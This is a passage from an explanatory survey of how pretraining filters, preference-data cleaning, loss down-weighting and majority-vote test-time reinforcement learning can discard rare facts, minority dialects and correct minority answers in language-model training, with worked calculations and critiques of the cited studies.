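A classifier filter needs a reference set that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of written explanations. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish this set from ordinary web pages, scores the whole corpus with it and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score of an ideal classifier:

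score(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)]

The two terms are the probabilities of page x in the reference set and in the web corpus. If question-and-answer pages make up 50% of the reference set and 1% of the web, they score 0.98. If news makes up 1% of the reference set and 10% of the web, it scores 0.09. Pages on local history that make up 0.1% of both score 0.5.

The classifier therefore penalizes kinds of text that the reference set under-represents, however well written or accurate, rather than penalizing rarity itself as a perplexity filter does. A strict filter would also drop the local history pages, because the question-and-answer pages would fill the quota first.

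Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on two reference sets made up mainly of questions and answers. It gave a well-formed, news-like page about companies' Covid donations a 0% chance of being high-quality and some meaningless code-like text a 100% chance. These examples come from the extremes of the ranking, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) applied ten filters for quality or for English to 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. They found that some quality classifiers behaved like topic filters. One classifier imitated the one used for GPT-3, an early large language model. Removing the 10% of pages it scored lowest would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. Keeping only the top 10% would keep 27% of the pages from news and media sites.

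Among occupations that a filter already scored low, pages that used more job-specific words scored no better, and sometimes worse. A home inspector's page about an unusual fault in old wiring might contain a rare fact, and this filter would be more likely to remove it than an average page.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested GPT-3's quality filter on high school newspapers and reported that it favoured text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

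Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters scored web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the texts in African American Language lower average scores. Texts in African American Language made up about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, a large web corpus, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the subset a classifier selected for educational value.

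These shares are approximate because an automatic system identified the dialect. When native speakers checked a sample from another corpus, they saw features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. The scores also depended on the type of text, with most of the filters rating transcripts of natural speech above song lyrics and social media posts.

### Better benchmark scores without a better fit

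Developers often justify classifier filters by saying that they would train on the reference set itself if it were large enough. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this idea by training models of 350 million parameters on different fractions of a web corpus, selected using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. However, as filtering became stricter, the models' loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. With some reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

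This happens because a page scores highly if it is both likely in the reference set and unlikely in the web corpus, so the filter favours the parts of the reference set that least resemble the web. The researchers divided one reference set into tenths by score. As they tightened the filter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth.

This selection can be useful. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues built a large reference set from the 20% of web pages closest to a smaller reference set, so that they had enough text to train on directly. A model trained on the large set scored 50.1%, while a model trained on the top 1% of web pages, selected using that set as the reference, scored 53.8%. The researchers conclude that such filters work mainly by removing bad text, and they advise developers not to reduce a corpus to a tiny "golden" subset.

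The rising loss on the bottom tenth is the more worrying result for rare knowledge. Those documents came from a collection the developer had chosen as good, and the models became worse at predicting them while the benchmark score improved. Some of the documents were probably lower quality, as Nait Saada and colleagues suggest, but the benchmark could not show whether the models had also lost correct information.

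### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering is necessary when a developer has enough compute to train a large model for a long time. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
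| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the full sample, repeating the data as often as necessary. They measured average loss on three other data sets: a cleaned web corpus, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of model-written texts. All three are much cleaner than raw web pages, so the test did not favour the unfiltered sample.

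The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when little computation was used for training. With the smallest model, it seemed unlikely ever to beat the four looser filters. But with models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

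The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could have put it at an unfair disadvantage, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then added deliberately bad text to the sample. One kind was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

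Both the random strings and the shuffled pages harmed the smallest model. As model size increased, the damage from the random strings almost disappeared, and the shuffled pages began to help. At 330 million parameters, most of the models trained on mixtures overtook the model trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The model trained on the largest mixture had not overtaken it by the end of the experiment but was still improving.

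Shuffled pages retain some information. For example, "France" and "Paris" still appear together when the sentence linking them is shuffled. A large model can also learn to recognize shuffled text and predict it differently, but it needs a cue to tell shuffled text from normal text. Models trained with shuffled pages were worse at predicting the first token of a normal page, where there is no cue yet.

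False statements in ordinary prose don't give a model such a cue that the text is bad. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if it were trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen. Their results therefore show that large models tolerate recognizably bad text, but not that they tolerate convincing errors.

### How much computation the whole web would need

The advantage of unfiltered data takes more training to reach as the corpus grows. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat RefinedWeb, about three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and about ten through a 10-billion-token sample. A model with 80 million parameters could no longer beat RefinedWeb with the largest sample.

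Mohri and colleagues used runs with up to 7 billion parameters to estimate how much compute would be needed before training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens beat training on RefinedWeb. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes through the data. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

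The estimate extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so four passes at 10³⁰ operations would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would instead train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes.

At current compute budgets, the evidence favours filtering. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens and found that filtered data gave significantly better results on eight tasks than a random sample of the same size. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found clear gains when it continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on filtered Romanian text. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute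 is the limiting factor.

### The chance that a fact survives

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model retains rare facts, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of the risk of losing them. Suppose a filter keeps each page with the same probability, and a fact appears on a given number of pages.

| Pages that state the fact | Chance that at least one survives if the filter keeps 50.4% | 13% | 2.1% |
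|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 34% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 75% | 19% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 88% |

Real filters favor some pages over others, so a fact is more likely to survive filtering than these figures suggest if it is on a Wikipedia-like page, and less likely if it is on a tradesperson's website. A model may still fail to recall a fact that survives on only one page, because recall depends strongly on how often a fact appears, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found.

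The damage also depends on how much data the developer would have trained on without the filter. A developer with enough compute for only 3.8 trillion tokens will use about 1.6% of a 240-trillion-token pool with or without the filter. A random sample of that size would omit most single-page facts too, so here the filter mainly changes which rare facts the model sees. The filter does more damage when the developer has enough compute to train on the discarded pages as well.

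For disputed claims, Mohri and colleagues derived a condition for when filtering helps. Let p be the true answer's share of the relevant pages, T the fraction of those pages that the filter keeps, and F the fraction it keeps of the pages with other answers. If a model reproduces the resulting frequencies, then

change in loss on the true answer = ln[p + (1 − p) · F/T]

Filtering helps when the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the false documents (F) than of the true ones (T). In the earlier case, ten documents give the true answer and ninety give a false one. If the filter keeps 30% of the false documents and 10% of the true ones, the true answer's share falls from 10% to 3.6%. If those rates are reversed, its share rises to 25%. The result depends on who writes the pages. A quality filter could raise the true answer's share if dissenting doctors publish it in well-edited journals, but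 lower it if patients report it on a forum.

Mohri and colleagues also checked how often web pages contradict established facts. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. The other subjects had similar or larger gaps. Exam questions mostly cover settled matters, so these results provide little evidence about topics on which most sources are wrong.

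### Facts from the discarded pages

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing particular facts. They applied the DCLM quality classifier to a web corpus and searched the low-scoring pages for factual disagreements. For example, one page gave Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gave 27 August. After checking both versions of each disputed fact against independent sources, they had 1,094 questions, which they asked 32 models to answer without access to any documents.

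Kimi K3, the best model, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, only one for 45.3%, and neither account or a wrong answer for 2.4%. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both for 5.5% on average. Models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common account. Higher frequency of the more common account mainly helped them recall the fact at all.

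Large models have thus learned at least one version of most of these facts, even though a standard filter would discard the pages where the researchers found them. But the researchers kept only accounts that they could confirm elsewhere, in sources such as Wikipedia, so the test excluded facts that existed only on discarded pages and can't show that filtering is harmless. A missing account also doesn't prove that a filter erased it, since the models' developers used different data and a model may have learned two dates but output only one.

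Pan and colleagues did not train models with and without the filter, and no published study appears to have made that comparison to see how a quality filter affects what models learn about particular facts.

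## Filtering and down-weighting the data that aligns a model

After pretraining, developers use much smaller data sets to shape how a language model answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. With preference data, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better. A filter can remove a rare skill or viewpoint more easily from a small data set than from a web corpus. Errors in preference data are also harder to confirm, because many labels record judgments that have no reference answer to check them against.

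### Learning from pairs of answers

Many pipelines use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it computes

margin = β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

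loss = −log σ(margin)

π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began, and β is a constant. The function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, the model's estimated probability that the chosen answer is better. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.693. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 2.127 at a margin of −2.

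Suppose three of four annotators prefer the same answer. If DPO trains on all four votes, the average loss is smallest at a margin of ln 3, or 1.10, where the estimated probability that an annotator prefers that answer is 75%. If the developer first replaces the votes with a single majority label, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so training keeps pushing the model towards the majority answer. Merging the votes therefore removes the fourth annotator's view before any filter runs.

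### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a model to learn from. Their method, Selective DPO, applies a form of small-loss selection to preference data:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train a separate model on each half with DPO.
2. Repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six reference models.
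3. Compute each pair's average loss under the three reference models that did not train on it.
4. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest loss and train the final model on them, from easiest to hardest.

The loss in step 3 measures how poorly the other pairs predict a label. It is likely to be high when most other pairs contradict the preference, but also when the task is rare and few other pairs resemble it.

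The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a data set of about 60,000 pairs. The table compares ordinary DPO with Selective DPO on two open models. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The adjusted rate corrects for the advantage of longer answers. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model and test | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
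| Mistral-7B, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, adjusted win rate | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, adjusted win rate | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The win rate rose by 9 to 16 percentage points, partly because the answers were longer. Adjusted for length, the gains were about 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama.

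To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller, cleaner data set. Training on these reversed pairs still made the model worse, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But reversing labels also corrupts the correct ones, which weakens this evidence. If 40 of 100 labels are wrong, reversing all 100 leaves 60 wrong. The result suggests that most of the difficult pairs were not mislabelled, but a substantial minority could have been.

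The listed examples are mixed. Three pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels. One asked for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three pairs with the highest loss were mislabelled. In one of these, the prompt asked only for punctuation, but the label favoured an answer that added a long description of a ferry route.

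Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in Mistral's GSM8K score partly to the filter's removal of mathematical pairs and partly to format, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Selective DPO and ordinary DPO differed by no more than two points on any of the four models tested. A developer who checked only win rates and MMLU would have missed the drop on GSM8K.

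Larger models could use more of the difficult data. In tests on the smaller data set, the best share to keep was about 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. A data set filtered for one model may lack examples that a larger model could learn from, as with facts that exceed a small model's capacity.

Other researchers recommend the opposite. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats pairs with small margins as more valuable because they produce larger updates. *DEFT* (2026) also favours answers that are difficult for a model before preference training. In DPO, the size of an update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. A large update helps if the label is right and the model can learn from it, but the margin alone doesn't show whether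 either is true.

### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two methods used GPT-4o to judge which answer was better, six used reward models, and five used other signs of quality, such as how many topics a prompt touched on. Yeh and Li applied every method to four data sets, trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

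One of the most successful methods used a committee of six public reward models, which flags a pair if at least four of them score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The developer can then remove the pair or flip its label. The table shows the average score of the trained models' answers, where higher is better.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
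|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs the committee flagged gave the highest score on all four data sets. Five of the approaches had both a removal and a flipping version, which allows 20 direct comparisons across the data sets. Removal scored higher in 16.

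To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. When an annotator dissents but is correct, removing the pair does less harm than flipping its label, because removal only loses the information, while flipping teaches the model the reverse of what the annotator meant.

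Removing more data did not always help. One method drops the pairs that most strongly contradict the reward models trained on the same data set. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the average score at every level tested, from 3.99 with 10% of the pairs removed to 3.73 with 40% removed.

A committee of reward models makes fewer errors than a single model only if its members make different errors. Suppose each of the six reward models wrongly rejects a correct label 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least four of them reject the same correct label only 1.7% of the time. If all six have learned the same error, the committee is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single model.

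### When the judge resembles the filter

Nobody knows which labels in these data sets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not count how many correct pairs each method removed. They judged the cleaning by the quality of the trained model's answers, and other models did most of the judging. GPT-4o cleaned the data in two of the methods and also compared the final answers. The committee included a reward model from the QRM family, and another QRM model was one of two additional scorers used to check the results.

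This overlap didn't give every method an advantage. Models trained on data that GPT-4o had cleaned by removal won or tied in only 49% of GPT-4o's comparisons on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. The main scorer was not on the committee, and GPT-4o's verdicts largely agreed with those of human annotators in a check on 50 prompts, so the overlap alone doesn't explain the results.

However, separate judge models can still make similar mistakes. Suppose an annotator prefers a correct but unpopular answer, and both the committee and the final scorer rate the popular false one higher. The committee removes the pair, the trained model gives the false answer more often, and the scorer rates the model higher, so the loss of a true claim looks like an improvement. Human judges with the same misconception would also miss the problem, so a test needs some questions whose answers have been established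 independently.

The comparisons with the uncleaned model also need careful reading because they count ties as successes. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each wins or ties 65% of the time. On UltraFeedback, the committee's removal method won or tied 65% of the time, so the small rise in average score is better evidence of an improvement than that rate.

Gao and colleagues' experiments have a related limitation. UltraFeedback's labels are based on GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo judged one of the benchmarks on which Selective DPO did well. A model that learned the GPT-4 family's preferences would score highly on that benchmark whether or not people shared them.

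### Down-weighting improbable tokens

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, −log p for each token of the example answer. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared it with a family of alternatives:

loss = (1 − pᵅ) / α

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p. At α = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The choice determines how strongly each token affects training, since the push on the model's score for the correct token is

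pᵅ · (1 − p)

| Probability of the correct token | Push with −log p | Push with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two losses are nearly the same for likely tokens, but the 1 − p loss gives almost no weight to unlikely ones. This makes it a noise-robust method in which the probabilities the model already assigns determine what counts as noise.

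Whether down-weighting helped depended on how much knowledge of the subject the model already had. On mathematics, models gave the training answers high probabilities before fine-tuning, and one averaged 0.81 per token. Changing the loss from −log p to 1 − p raised that model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 22.7% to 36.5%. Keeping −log p but skipping every token with probability below 0.2 worked about as well, at 38.2%.

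On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, neither loss had a consistent advantage. The third test used puzzles made of letters drawn with keyboard characters. The models had probably never seen such puzzles, and the average probability was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them after training with −log p and none after training with 1 − p. Three other models also solved none with 1 − p, but they solved only about 1% with −log p, so most of the evidence for a large gap comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Training with −log p also did better in tests on languages with little training data.

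### New facts and corrections

These experiments measured skills rather than individual facts, but the formula suggests what would happen to a new fact. A model that has no information about a person's birthday gives the correct date a probability of about 1/365. The push towards that date is 0.997 with −log p but only 0.0027 with 1 − p, which is 365 times weaker. A rule that skips tokens with a probability below 0.2 gives no push, however often the example appears, unless related training first raises the date's probability.

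Li and colleagues suggest that developers choose a loss by measuring the probabilities a model gives to the new data. Averaging these probabilities could hide the facts that matter most. If the model gives 990 tokens a probability of 0.8 and ten tokens that state new facts a probability of 0.003, the average is 0.79. The data set then looks as familiar as the mathematics did, and a developer who chose the 1 − p loss would barely teach the model the new facts.

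Corrections pose a harder problem because a model that is 99% confident in a false answer gives the true one a probability of at most 0.01, so 1 − p treats the correction much like a typing error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that predicted probability can be misleading when a model confidently hallucinates.

The alternative losses also change what a model learns from a split source. If the model can match any set of proportions, and a share qᵢ of the examples gives answer i, then for values of α between 0 and 1 the loss is smallest when

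pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ^(1/(1 − α))

This is the formula for sampling at a temperature of 1 − α. In the earlier example with ninety documents for answer A and ten for answer B, the loss −log p leaves B with 10%. At α = 0.5, B falls to 1.2%, and at α = 1 it falls to zero. The same change helps a true answer that competes with scattered errors, as sampling at a low temperature does. A user can change the sampling temperature later, but a model trained this way has already lost much of its information about the original proportions.

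These results support using different losses for different purposes. Down-weighting improbable tokens can help a model apply what it already knows, but learning facts and corrections that are new to it requires the strong updates that log likelihood provides.

### Noise, variation or no opinion

When annotators choose different answers, developers have to decide what the disagreement means. Researchers defend three broad positions.

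The traditional view is that each item has one right label and disagreement obscures it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the usual remedy of keeping the most common label and discarding the rest. This works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If three such annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Some developers drop disputed items altogether. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus.

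Developers who take the noise view can still keep some unusual answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters people by their estimated attentiveness, and in one experiment keeps the top 80%. Such a filter can keep attentive people who disagree with the majority, provided that their disagreement doesn't lower their estimated attentiveness.

Defenders of human label variation reply that many items have no single right label. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances in general. Eighty-two said it did, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. Their answers depended on how they related electronics to technology. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's label. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest recording the reasons for other answers, as courts do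 when they publish dissenting opinions.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, measured how often choosing a single best answer discards other acceptable ones. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local life. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of its three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so keeping only one would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted.

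That percentage alone doesn't show that the answers reflected different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues report that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical considerations. The study does show that an answer can lose a vote and still be acceptable, a distinction that is lost when answers are reduced to a single score.

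A third group doubts that the labels always express preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion about. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training models on human judgments.

They looked for annotators who had judged the same or similar material more than once. In a data set called PRISM, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, PluriHarms, an annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

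The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical content clearly different scores. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, four came from problems with the task, and one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the shares don't show that most annotations lack a real preference.

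Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as noise, because random errors should largely cancel out, whereas these annotators gave systematically lower harm ratings. They also argue that a richer statistical model of noise would not be enough, since a missing preference, a badly worded question and a real difference of opinion call for different remedies.

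However, filtering by consistency has its own bias, because someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who weighs each case may vary more. This could partly explain the link between consistency and high harm ratings. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

The three positions conflict less once the type of question is clear. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with an observable answer, such as counting a name in a document, from tasks that allow reasonable disagreement and tasks that depend on personal beliefs. If people disagree about a count, someone has made an error, but disagreement about what makes a good summary often involves no error, although some answers there are careless too.

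They also warn that agreement does not prove quality. In one project, researchers sought high agreement on how violent television programmes were, and their detailed rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Factual dissent and differences of value

A developer who keeps minority preferences does not necessarily protect correct beliefs held by a minority. If three of four people prefer a gold necklace as a gift, a model can reasonably mention both gold and silver. But if three of four physicians in 1980 attributed ulcers to stress, the cause of ulcers did not depend on how many physicians held that view. A model that reproduced the 75–25 split would preserve the correct view without indicating that it was correct.

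Some apparent disagreements arise because the question is incomplete. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. An answer that explains both events resolves the disagreement, but a pipeline that rewards only "1957" discards a relevant fact.

Asking the same person again and asking more people can separate some causes of disagreement:

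| Cause of an unusual label | Same person asked again | More people asked | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclick or misreading | Usually changes the answer | Most choose another label | Correct or remove the label |
| No settled opinion | Often changes the answer | The split may shift with wording | Rewrite the question or give the label less weight |
| Different values | Usually repeats the answer | A stable minority agrees | Keep both views |
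| False belief | Usually repeats the answer | A stable minority may agree | Check the facts |
| Correct factual dissent | Usually repeats the answer | A stable minority may agree | Check the facts |

Neither test distinguishes the last three causes. A person who confidently believes a falsehood can be as consistent as one who knows the truth. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to decide whether the question is factual and then find evidence other than the votes.

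Methods designed for differences in values therefore help only partly with factual disputes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score of a standard reward model with a probability for each possible rating. If half of the annotators love an answer and half dislike it, the distribution can have two peaks instead of being reduced to a mediocre average. It preserves a factual dispute in the same way, but doesn't show which side is right.

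*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the pairs on which the group's labels disagree with a general reward model's scores, which leaves a third to a half of the data. This suits the purpose because the general model already reflects the preferences in the removed pairs. On factual questions, the same rule would keep both the group's correct dissent and its mistakes.

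Many preference pairs mix facts and values. Suppose one answer is short and correct, while the other is friendly and detailed but contains a false date. An annotator who chooses the friendly answer may like its tone, may have missed the error or may believe the date. The label is the same in all three cases, and DPO makes the whole answer more likely, including the false date. Separate labels for accuracy and style would let a developer correct the date without discarding the annotator's preference for the style.

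## Training a model on its own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without labels, so it doesn't need people or other models to judge the answers, as cleaning preference data does. The model answers each question many times, its most frequent answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match it. Researchers call this label a majority-vote pseudo-label, though the most frequent answer often has well under half of the votes. The vote filters out scattered mistakes, but it also rejects a correct answer whenever the model gives some wrong answer more often.

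### Rewards for agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give each answer a reward according to whether it matches the label.
4. Update the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

The reward for an answer aᵢ is

R(aᵢ) = 1 if aᵢ is the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

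The effect of a reward also depends on how many answers share it. Zuo and colleagues mainly used GRPO, a training algorithm that subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If a share f of the answers match the label, this gives

push on a matching answer = √((1 − f) / f)

push on any other answer = −√(f / (1 − f))

When 90% of the answers agree, each matching answer gets a push of 0.33 and each dissenting answer gets −3. When the most common answer makes up only 17% of the answers, the pushes are 2.2 and −0.45. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *What If Consensus Lies?* that in the second case a few weakly supported answers can dominate the update. The first case is worse for a minority answer, because the update pushes each dissenting answer down strongly.

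Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on each test's questions, without the answers. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

A model that only learned to repeat its initial majority answers could not score higher than those answers did. On AMC, another school competition, a smaller model ended more than 20 percentage points above that limit. The labels improve as the model improves, and practice on one problem can help with others. On MATH-500, the method performed almost as well as training on the true answers.

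Training on the majority answer can also work when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards for individual answers matched what the true labels would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most also differed from the wrong label, and so correctly received no reward.

However, the share of correct rewards is a poor measure of how training treats the correct answers. Suppose 12 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result, six are right, and the other 46 are scattered mistakes. The 46 scattered mistakes correctly get 0, so 72% of the rewards are correct. But all six right answers also get 0, and the 12 answers that share the wrong result get 1.

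### Problems that get worse while the average improves

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared each problem's share of right answers at the first three checkpoints with its share at the last five. A problem counted as degraded if the model initially got it right at least half the time and that share then fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counted as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

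Across three models and two tests, training worsened performance on 21.6% of the problems and taught the models to solve 0.7%. The models already solved another 44.5% reliably, so training mostly made them more consistent on those. Results on MATH-500 varied widely between models.

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
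| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The ratio of degraded to learned problems exaggerates the harm because the learned category leaves out many improvements. It excludes problems that go from 30% to 90%, for example, and problems that improve before the first checkpoints. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points of accuracy although only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned.

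The figures for Llama-3.2-3B are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that the share of right answers fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the degraded problems. Even if the model did as well as the definitions allow on all the other problems, its final accuracy could be at most about 45%, below the reported 52.1%. The accuracy figure may come from a different checkpoint, but Lin and colleagues do not explain the gap.

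Other results suggest that the damage is smaller. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version that turns the votes into preference pairs and trains on them with DPO. After training on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had got right. It lost the other 10% or so, but average accuracy would hide this loss because the model also solved new problems.

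Yan and colleagues found a loss of minority answers more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on AIME 2025 and then tested it on AMC. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. The untrained model occasionally solved some problems that the trained model no longer solved in 16 attempts. On two other tests, this share fell by only one to two points.

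### How a correct minority answer disappears

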